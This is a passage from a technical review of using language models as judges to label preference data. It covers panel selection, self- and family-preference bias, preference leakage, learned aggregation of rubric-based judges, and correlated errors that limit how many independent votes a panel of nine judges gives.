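|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Eval winner: Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini | 0.428 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
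| PandaLM-Eval winner: Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 0.396 | 0.673 | 0.400 |
| MT-Bench winner: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | 0.273 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |

Testing each dataset's winning panel on the other two datasets gives six comparisons with GPT-4o alone. The panel did better in only one of them, when the PandaLM-Eval winner judged Fair-Eval. The MT-Bench winner did worst, with a kappa of 0.273 on Fair-Eval.

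Selection is probably part of the explanation. Arif and colleagues picked each winner using the same labels they then used to score it, and among 57 panels some will do well by luck. On 80 questions, a difference of 0.10 in kappa is only about five questions. Suppose ten panels were equally good but luck spread their kappas with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten would, on average, score about 0.08 above its true level, which is most of the winner's lead over GPT-4o on Fair-Eval. The 57 panels share members, so they count as far fewer than 57 independent tries, but ten is a reasonable guess. Choosing the panel on one half of the labelled pairs and scoring it on the other half would have removed this advantage.

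The winners also seem to suit peculiarities of the datasets they won on. On Fair-Eval, Arif and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with people who preferred Vicuna's answer and with people who preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4o agreed with 92% of the labels for Vicuna but only 59% of those for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with 88% and 51%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B make up the MT-Bench winner, so both of its judges leaned towards Vicuna on Fair-Eval. The two Gemma models had nearly equal agreement rates for both sets of labels, and the three best panels on Fair-Eval all include Gemma 2 27B.

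One of the published panels, which combines both Gemma models with both GPT models, does look better than GPT-4o alone on average, at 0.491 against 0.475. It scored 0.415, 0.639 and 0.418 on the three sets, beating GPT-4o on two and falling behind on PandaLM-Eval. But its higher average comes from Fair-Eval, the smallest set, and anyone who picks this panel now is again choosing it after seeing the scores.

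### Why one judge labelled the final dataset

Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o alone for the final labels for three reasons. It had performed consistently well, while the performance of panels and debates varied a lot between sets. It was also cheaper and simpler to run. Finally, the answers in their dataset would come from Llama and Gemma models, so GPT-4o would not be judging answers from its own family.

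Cost is a sound reason to use GPT-4o as a single judge, since the alternatives offered no dependable gain. Consistency is a weaker reason, because GPT-4o came only third among the six single judges on Fair-Eval, and its kappa varied more between sets than that of the four-model panel with both Gemma and both GPT models.

For the dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt, Gemma 2 9B suggested improvements, and Llama revised its answer. After three rounds of feedback, GPT-4o chose the best of three responses as the preferred answer, and the other two became rejected ones. GPT-4o's kappas come mostly from pairs written by different models. Successive drafts of one answer are probably harder to tell apart, so the labels in the finished dataset may be less reliable than the test scores suggest.

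The usual way to find out whether such labels are good enough is to train a model on them, which Arif, Farid and colleagues (2025) leave to future work. They report that answers from the Llama and Gemma loop beat Llama's alone 71.8% of the time and Gemma's alone 73.8% of the time. But GPT-4o judged those comparisons, and they tested the method of generating answers, not the effect of training on the labels.

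### Judges and answers from their own family

The third reason for choosing GPT-4o depends on how strongly judges favour answers from their own model (self-preference) or from related models (family preference). Fair-Eval cannot settle this because its answers come from only two sources, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna, so a family preference looks the same as a preference for anything else that distinguishes Vicuna's answers, such as their length or layout. Arif and colleagues warn that the set may favour GPT-3.5-Turbo when the judge is a GPT model, yet GPT-4o leans towards Vicuna in their own figures. They suggest that Vicuna's answers resemble GPT's because its developers trained it on conversations with GPT models. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers should resemble GPT's at least as closely, and both Llama judges leaned towards Vicuna even more than GPT-4o did.

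A judge that picks its own answer may also simply be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing several judges' opinions of the same answer. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, they calculated:

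self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also rated its answers best, and its self-preference was 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average effect slightly, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the study shows that the judges disagree about these answers but not which judges are right.

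Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a similar comparison to measure how much judges favour their own model family when choosing between pairs of answers. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and none judged its own answers. The researchers first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased (16 percentage points) and Yi looked neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a lift of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

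Familiarity may explain some of this. Each word, or piece of a word, was about twice as predictable to a judge when the answer came from its own family. Controlling for predictability in the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that predictability caused it. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, which fits Llama's small lift here.

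Some researchers doubt that most measured self-preference is real. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed 89.6% of the effect, on average, to judges' uncertainty. A judge that got a hard question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, so it may choose its own wrong answer, but it might just as easily have chosen the same wrong answer from another model.

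This objection applies to only some of Ansari and colleagues' results. A judge that ranked answers at random would put every answer at about 4.5 on average, so it would appear to favour its own answers if they were weak. Random errors could therefore explain why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers at 6.7 when the others ranked them at 7.0. But the others ranked GPT-5.6 Terra's answers at about 3.7, so random errors would have made Terra rank its own answers worse, closer to 4.5. Instead, it ranked them at about 1.4.

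### The 20-model study behind a news report

In June 2026, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* reported that smarter models are not fairer judges and are often more biased. Its source is *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 models on 100 general tasks. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10, then paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. They measured self-preference bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

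Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest self-preference, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine, chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

The paper supports the first half of the news report's claim better than the second. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between how good a model's answers are and how much it favours its own. Of the 13 models that could reliably pick out a much better answer, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. A developer therefore cannot assume that a strong judge is fair, but has little reason to expect it to be especially biased.

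The two answers in each of these pairs are equally good only according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a preference between them need not be bias, although Tech Times also wrote that it must be. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, in a sample that over-represented close calls, and agreed with the two models on whether the answers were equally good in about 80% of pairs. If the models overrate Claude's answers, for instance, the other answer in a pair would often be better, and Claude would be right to choose it.

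Yang and colleagues reduced the bias in four models by having them choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. The average reduction was 31.5%, but more than half of it came from LongCat-Flash-Chat.

### What mixing families can do

A panel drawn from several families can dilute these preferences. In one test, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to various models with the accuracy that people assigned. The gaps had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. Adding a second judge from the same family helps less. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of judges' biases more generally, such a judge recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias, and which outside family worked best depended on the bias.

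A panel's mix of judges also has to suit the answers being compared. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two answers reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Those results were not necessarily worse, since the balanced panel matched the human consensus on only 57% of pairs, with ties allowed as a label.

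Family preference may matter less for many preference datasets than these figures imply. Developers often take both answers in a pair from the model they are training, so a judge from that model's family is related to both. The same applies to Arif and colleagues' dataset, where every response came from the same loop between Llama and Gemma. Family preference would have given a Llama judge no obvious reason to favour one response over another, so avoiding it was a weaker reason for choosing GPT-4o than it first appears. It would have been a better reason to use a judge other than GPT-4o when they compared the loop's answers with GPT-4o's own.

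### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because of that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged contests between these "student" models.

The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score for that student is 20%. The score for the pair of judges is the average of their two students' scores.

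With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. So leakage can be large, but it depends on the models involved. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o and Gemini as judges with closely related models, the score fell to 8.9%. With more distantly related models, it was 2.8%.

These figures are for students trained to imitate a judge's answers. A student trained only on a judge's preference labels picks up much less of the judge's style, and when Li and colleagues trained students this way with DPO, the score was 5.2%. That figure is more relevant to a dataset like Arif and colleagues'. If a developer trains a model on GPT-4o's labels and then uses GPT-4o to grade it, a small part of the measured improvement may reflect GPT-4o's bias towards that model rather than better answers.

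Asking a judge whether an answer came from its own student would not help, because the judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues tried this. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A simpler precaution is to have people, or a judge from an unrelated model family, grade the trained model.

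## Combining ten specialised judges with a learned formula

Most of the panels described so far had every judge decide which answer was better overall and weighted the votes equally. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) instead had ten judges each score an answer on a single quality, then trained a small model to combine the ten scores into one preference score.

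The qualities are truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. Each judge is a language model with its own rubric, a set of instructions that defines the quality and describes what earns each score from 0 to 4. The rubrics are meant to keep the qualities separate. For example, the truthfulness judge has to ignore tone and usefulness, and can give no more than 0.9 to an answer with a demonstrably false central claim.

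### From ten scores to one

The simplest learned combination gives each judge a weight:

preference score = b + w₁ × (judge 1's score) + … + w₁₀ × (judge 10's score)

Training chooses the constant b and the weights that minimise the average squared error between the predictions and a set of known preference scores, and leaves the judges unchanged.

This example uses invented scores from three of the judges for the two answers about warfarin. Multiplying the plain average by 2.5 puts it on a ten-point scale. The learned formula uses weights of 1.5 for truthfulness, 0.6 for clarity and 0.4 for conciseness, with b at zero.

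| | Truthfulness | Clarity | Conciseness | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (ibuprofen is fine) | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Answer B (take paracetamol instead) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The dangerous answer has the higher average score because it is clear and short. The weights reverse the result, but only because the imaginary labellers cared most about truth. If they had preferred short, reassuring answers, training would have given conciseness the largest weight.

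Sprejer and colleagues used two formulas that are more flexible. One, a generalised additive model (GAM), replaces each judge's weight with a curve and adds up the results. Raising the truthfulness score from 0.6 to 1.6 could then add three points to the total, while raising it from 2.6 to 3.6 adds only half a point. Plotting the ten curves shows how the model treats each judge. But a GAM adds the same number of points for a given clarity score whether or not the answer is true.

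A small neural network can make the credit for one quality depend on another. It computes several weighted sums of the ten scores, sets any negative sum to zero, and combines the results with a second set of weights. For example, one sum might be truthfulness + clarity − 4. An answer that scored 0.6 for truthfulness would get no credit from that sum unless its clarity score was above 3.4, while an answer that scored 3.6 would only need a clarity score above 0.4. The network has between 32 and 128 of these sums, which are much harder to interpret than ten curves.

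### The UltraFeedback data

The answers came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), one of the 2023 datasets in which GPT-4 replaced human labellers. It has 63,967 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores produced 340,025 preference pairs.

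Cui and colleagues found some evidence that scoring qualities separately helps. They trained one reward model on the four separate scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same three outside datasets to both, and tested them on four sets of human preferences. The model trained on separate scores did better by 3.2 percentage points on one set and by a point or less on the others. However, GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it gave the separate scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, which could also explain the difference.

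### Most of the gain came from rescaling

Sprejer and colleagues took 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback and had Llama 3.1 405B, rather than people, give each answer a preference score from 0 to 10. The model scored each answer while playing one of 14 personas, chosen at random, such as a professor, a child, a therapist, a novelist or a lawyer. Each persona had a short description, and the researchers prompted the model to use its own taste.

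They trained the formulas on 80% of the samples and tested them on the remaining 400. R², the share of variance explained, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The judges' average score easily beat the best single judge, but that judge scored only one quality. A fairer comparison would have been with one strong judge asked to rate the answer's overall quality, and Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that stronger baselines could narrow the gap.

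The neural network's lead over the average is 0.080, and linear regression accounts for 0.046 of that, or 58%. According to the paper, the regression's input was the ten-judge average, so it could stretch or shift that average but not give the judges different weights. That doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so more than half of the gain would not have changed any labels. Even if the regression had weighted the judges separately, the more flexible formulas would have added only 0.034. Sprejer and colleagues don't report how often any of the methods picks the right answer in a pair.

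The difference between the GAM and the neural network is negligible, given that the margin of error on each R² is roughly ±0.06 with 400 test samples. There is therefore no sign that the neural network benefited from letting the effect of one quality depend on another.

The size of the lead also depends heavily on how well the average performs. In a July 2025 blog post, Faustino, a member of the team, described an earlier version from a 48-hour hackathon, with 10,000 answers and eight personas. The neural network's R² was 0.57, almost the same as in the later paper, but the average's was only 0.24. The scale of the scores may explain the average's poor result, but the personas and some of the rubrics also changed between versions. Still, anyone reading about a large gain over "simple averaging" should check whether the average was adjusted to the target's scale.

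### Judges predicting another model

The more serious objection is that these results show how well the ten judges predict Llama's preferences. Giving Llama a persona adds nothing to its knowledge, so if it doesn't know about the drug interaction, all 14 personas may prefer Answer A. Training would then reduce the weight of a truthfulness judge that had correctly given Answer A a low score. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the system against a small set of human scores, which they had not yet done.

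The GAM's fit depended on the target it was trained to predict. Its R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695 when the target was the average of all 14 personas. With GPT-4's original UltraFeedback scores as the target, R² was 0.625, and with single personas it ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

The judges were no better in the 0.695 test. The formula's inputs don't include the persona, so it cannot predict that a child will dislike an answer that a professor likes. Averaging across personas removes those disagreements from the target.

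The way Sprejer and colleagues combine the judges seems to limit performance more than the diversity of preferences does, although they conclude the opposite. If the GAM predicts the average persona equally well in both tests, the choice of persona accounts for about 17% of the variation in the original scores. Another 25% is variation in the average persona's score that the formula fails to predict. The 17% also suggests that Llama's scores vary little between personas, even ones as different as a child and a chief executive.

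An average of the personas' opinions would be a poor target for expert labels. For the warfarin question, a developer wants a pharmacist's opinion, not one averaged with a child's and a novelist's. Collecting the opinions from people would also be expensive, since 14 opinions on each of 1,600 training answers come to 22,400 scores.

### Distorted judges and distorted training labels

A judge's scoring can change when a developer rewords its rubric or updates the model. Sprejer and colleagues simulated this by making the judges harsher, more generous or less likely to give extreme scores, or by shifting their scores up or down. The plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned formulas stayed fairly stable.

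They explain that training fits a separate correction to each judge. This works only if the formula is trained on the distorted scores. If the judges change later, the developer has to rerun them on the training answers and refit the formula. The distortions also preserved each judge's ranking of the answers. A judge that started scoring worse answers higher would be harder to correct.

Errors in the training labels did more damage. R² stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the labels had random noise of about three points either way. It fell below 0.40 when half the labels came from simulated raters who were consistently too harsh or too generous, or who compressed every score into the range from 2 to 8. The harm to preference labels may be smaller than the drop in R² suggests, because scoring every answer too low or too high by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A shared preference among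 raters for short, reassuring answers would be worse, but the tests did not include one.

The GAM also gave little importance to some judges that an expert might care about. Over 20 training runs, truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency had the clearest effects, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth had the weakest. The harmlessness rubric gives its lowest scores to dangerous medical advice, but those scores would have almost no effect in a formula trained this way, which would depend on the truthfulness judge to reject Answer A. This may be partly due to the training data, since a harmlessness judge can add little when nearly every answer is harmless.

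### Learned weights with real labels

Training on pairs of answers would bring the method closer to preference labelling. In *PReMISE* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scores both answers on every rubric, and a formula uses the differences between the scores to predict which answer people preferred. *PReMISE* uses 1,000 human comparisons from each dataset for training and another 250 for testing.

Learned weights could also prevent weak judges from outvoting a strong one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts labelled each of 100 samples. The majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts' majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking alone. The margin of error is about nine points, so the difference could be due to chance. A developer would need expert labels to learn which judge to give more weight.

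*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested learned weights on much larger sets of human labels. Its system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, has ten models score the same text on the same quality. For each judge, a separate predictor uses features such as the text's length, readability and topic to estimate the probability that the judge's score will be close to the human one. The system then selects the judges with the highest probabilities and weights their scores in proportion to those probabilities. If it selects three judges with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

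The weights might need to change from item to item. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as other judges at checking whether short answers stuck to their sources, but it gave full marks to too many long answers that didn't stick to theirs. The system selected it less often for long answers.

The table compares the methods by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, so rescaling an average cannot improve the result. Half the tests are on summaries and half are on question answering from retrieved documents, where "grounded" means that the documents support the answer. The fixed weights come from a linear regression on all ten judges, so they are the closest equivalent to the simple formula above.

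| Task and quality | Best single judge | Plain average | Fixed learned weights | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: complete | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summaries: grounded | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: relevant | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Question answering: complete | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Question answering: grounded | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Question answering: relevant | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

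Fixed weights beat the plain average in four of the six tests, but only once by more than 0.02. Choosing judges for each item worked better. Li and colleagues write that Jury-on-Demand did best in all six tests, although in their own results it was slightly behind on the test of whether summaries were grounded.

The learned formula's largest lead over the best single judge, on the completeness of answers to questions, does not show closer agreement with human judgement. Li and colleagues had no human labels for completeness, so they deleted sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. The predictors take answer length into account, so they may have learned to recognise the deletions. On the other five tests, the lead was never more than 0.05.

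The datasets for each task and quality contain between 4,096 and 9,206 labelled items, of which 60% go to training and 20% to tuning. A developer would therefore need roughly 3,300 to 7,400 labels for each quality to be judged, before any thinning of the larger sets. At the earlier estimate of $14 for one professional's opinion, the smaller number would cost about $46,000. A developer could recover that cost over a large dataset, especially if the predictors also worked on new material. When Li and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, Jury-on-Demand beat a fixed jury and every individual judge on six of the seven datasets. The winning panels in Arif and colleagues' study transferred much less well.

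### Imitating individual people

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer labels because it tried to imitate one evaluator at a time. Its 32 trained annotators judged pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. They also explained their decisions aloud while watching a replay of their work. To imitate an annotator, a model read up to eight of that person's earlier judgements, sometimes with the reasons, and then judged a new pair.

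The best results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. It matched the annotator's choice 58.1% of the time on harmlessness, up from 48.2% without examples, and 55.8% of the time on helpfulness, up from 50.0%. Across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, the average gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The average imitation did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts a person's most frequent answer.

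However, it did capture some of an annotator's individual preferences, since replacing their examples with other people's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. The models without examples almost never chose neutral, whereas people did so on 44% of the harmlessness pairs.

Each imitation drew its examples from 40 labelled pairs. An annotator took about a minute to judge a pair and nearly five more to explain the judgement, so 40 pairs with reasons would take about four hours. A busy specialist could manage that, but He and colleagues tested the method only on trained annotators, and even its best version was wrong on more than 40% of pairs.

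## Nine judges that gave about two independent votes

Fitting weights for the judges can take thousands of labels, while a majority vote takes none. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. The errors of language models on a panel are usually not independent.

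### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the earlier example of three judges, each 80% accurate and with unrelated mistakes, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%. With five such judges, the majority would be right on 94.2%, and with nine, on 98.0%.

The first condition is that each judge does better than chance, which for a choice between two answers means being right more than half the time. Below that level, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. The second condition is that the judges' mistakes are independent, meaning that once we know which answer is better, one judge being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

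If two of the three judges always give the same verdict, they outvote the third whenever it disagrees. The panel is then right on 80% of pairs, the same as either of those two alone. Replacing the third judge with one that is right on 95% of pairs leaves the panel's accuracy unchanged, 15 percentage points below that of its best member.

A panel can work well even if its judges often disagree. Three independent judges, each 80% accurate, are unanimous on only 52% of pairs. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that when accuracy is below 80% and the panel is large enough, some dissent is more likely than a correct majority. Judges that almost always agree may be excellent, or they may make the same mistakes.

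### What nine judges achieved

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a real panel of nine models fell short of independence. The models came from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Three of the four tests used inference questions. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 crowd workers, which show how contested the answer is, and the most common label served as the reference. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, drawn equally from the thirds with low, medium and high disagreement among the workers. Only the fourth test used preference data, 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

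| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge makes its usual kinds of mistake at its usual rate, but independently of the others. On the inference datasets, the simulation used separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items. Kohli calls the difference between the simulated accuracy and the panel's actual accuracy the Condorcet gap. It was 22.0 percentage points on MNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench.

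The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the panel made 73 mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone made 45. Picking the best of nine judges after seeing their scores overstates the winner's accuracy, but only by about one point with this many pairs, so most of Claude's 2.8-point lead is probably real.

### How to count effective votes

The number of effective votes depends on how strongly the judges' mistakes are correlated. For two judges, the correlation is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. The average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 items. Two such judges would both be wrong on about 106 items if their mistakes were unrelated, but with a correlation of 0.391 they are both wrong on about 191.

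Averaging *k* independent judges divides the random variation in their errors by *k*. When the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variation by a smaller number, and that number is the effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges on MNLI, where the average correlation was 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the average correlation was 0.440, it gives 1.99.

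Adding more judges soon helps very little. On MNLI, three judges gave an average of 1.69 effective votes, five gave 1.96, and all nine gave 2.18. As the panel grows, the formula's result approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

That ceiling assumes that new judges would be as correlated as the existing ones, but they may be more correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three inference datasets and obtained 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, fewer on each dataset than Kohli's nine judges gave. Results look similar on datasets of rated answers. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of 13 judges, reports average correlations that imply a ceiling of about 2.0 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. Some of that correlation may be agreement about which answers are good, in which case the real ceilings are higher.

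### Hard items and shared mistakes

Judges can err on the same items without sharing a bias, because some items are hard for all of them. Suppose nine judges are each right 99% of the time on half the items and 37% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 68%, about the same as Kohli's judges on MNLI. Even if they vote independently on every item, the majority is right on only about 60% of items, because on the hard half a majority vote is right less often than a single judge.

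Kohli compared the models with people by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 crowd labels, so any correlation between the human labels could come only from the items. Ten human labels gave 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which correspond to correlations of about 0.08 and 0.16, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. Items that people find hard therefore explain only part of the models' overlap. The rest could come from items that are hard only for models, or from tendencies that the models share. In either case, a developer who buys labels from more judges of the same kind won't correct the mistakes.

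Some of these mistakes are debatable. At least 80% of the crowd workers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the crowd workers had given the same answer as the panel. The panel chose "contradiction" on about half of these items, though people used that label for only a sixth of all items. The models seem to apply that label more broadly than people do. But the nine judges still gave only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items, so debatable labels don't fully explain why the panel gave so few independent votes.

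The nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Independent judges would have had an error rate of about 0.02%. A system that calls an expert only when the judges disagree would miss all 29 errors. The error rate is probably lower on preference pairs with a clear winner.

### Step-by-step reasoning and mixed families

Kohli tried several ways of making the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Reasoning may also have moved the judges towards a strict logical reading that crowd workers don't use.

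Mixing model families helped only slightly. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family gave 1.93 effective votes, less than the average of 2.09 for all groups of seven. The gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11. It was larger still in *SynthAVE* (2026), a labelling system for e-commerce, where correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

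The developer's name is therefore a rough guide to which judges will make different mistakes, and a labelled sample is a better guide. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced one or two of them with models ranked 15th to 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong models they removed had largely duplicated others on the panel. But they picked each new panel from thousands of candidates using the same items they scored it on, so some of the gain is luck.

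### Dawid-Skene estimation and accuracy weighting

A developer could also keep all the judges and count some votes more than others. Dawid-Skene estimation, a method from 1979, does this without any reference labels. For preference pairs it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional label.
2. For each judge, count how often it votes for A and for B when the provisional label is A, and do the same when it is B.
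3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that A or B is the better answer in each pair, given all the votes.
4. Treat the new probabilities as the provisional labels and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they stop changing.

Suppose a judge votes for B on 90% of the pairs labelled B and 30% of those labelled A. It is then three times as likely to vote for B when B is better as when A is better. Starting from even odds, one vote for B raises the probability that B is better to 75%, and a second vote from a judge with the same rates raises it to 90%. The increase to 90% is valid only if the judges are independent. If the second judge always copies the first, the probability should stay at 75%. Judges that share mistakes also look more accurate than they are, because their own votes helped to produce the provisional labels.

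Accuracy weighting uses reference labels to measure each judge's accuracy. Kohli divided the items into five parts and weighted each judge's vote on one part by its accuracy on the other four. The label with the largest total weight won. Kohli did this for each part in turn, so no item helped set the weights used to label it.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
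| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene gave the best result, a gain of 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, which closed 10.5% of the Condorcet gap. It did worse than a plain vote on MNLI.

Accuracy weighting had little chance of helping because the judges' weights were too similar. On MNLI they ranged from about 0.64 to 0.72. The four strongest judges had a combined weight of 2.78 and the five weakest 3.30, so the strongest four could never outvote the rest, and weighting could only break ties. There were 11 ties on MNLI, and weighting gained 0.2 points, or two items. On RewardBench, four judges as accurate as Claude could outvote the other five only if those five averaged below 76% accuracy.

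Kohli also tried giving less weight to judges whose mistakes overlapped. This raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1%, closing 21% of the gap, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Because the results were so unstable, Kohli left this method out of the headline claim that aggregation closes at most 11% of the gap.

The paper concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from these judges, but its experiments don't support such a broad claim. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 41% of the gap on RewardBench and 46% on SNLI. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, although some of those votes were lucky, since there were nine judges and only three possible labels. The methods tested couldn't reliably identify the correct votes.

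### Finding the best judge takes labels too

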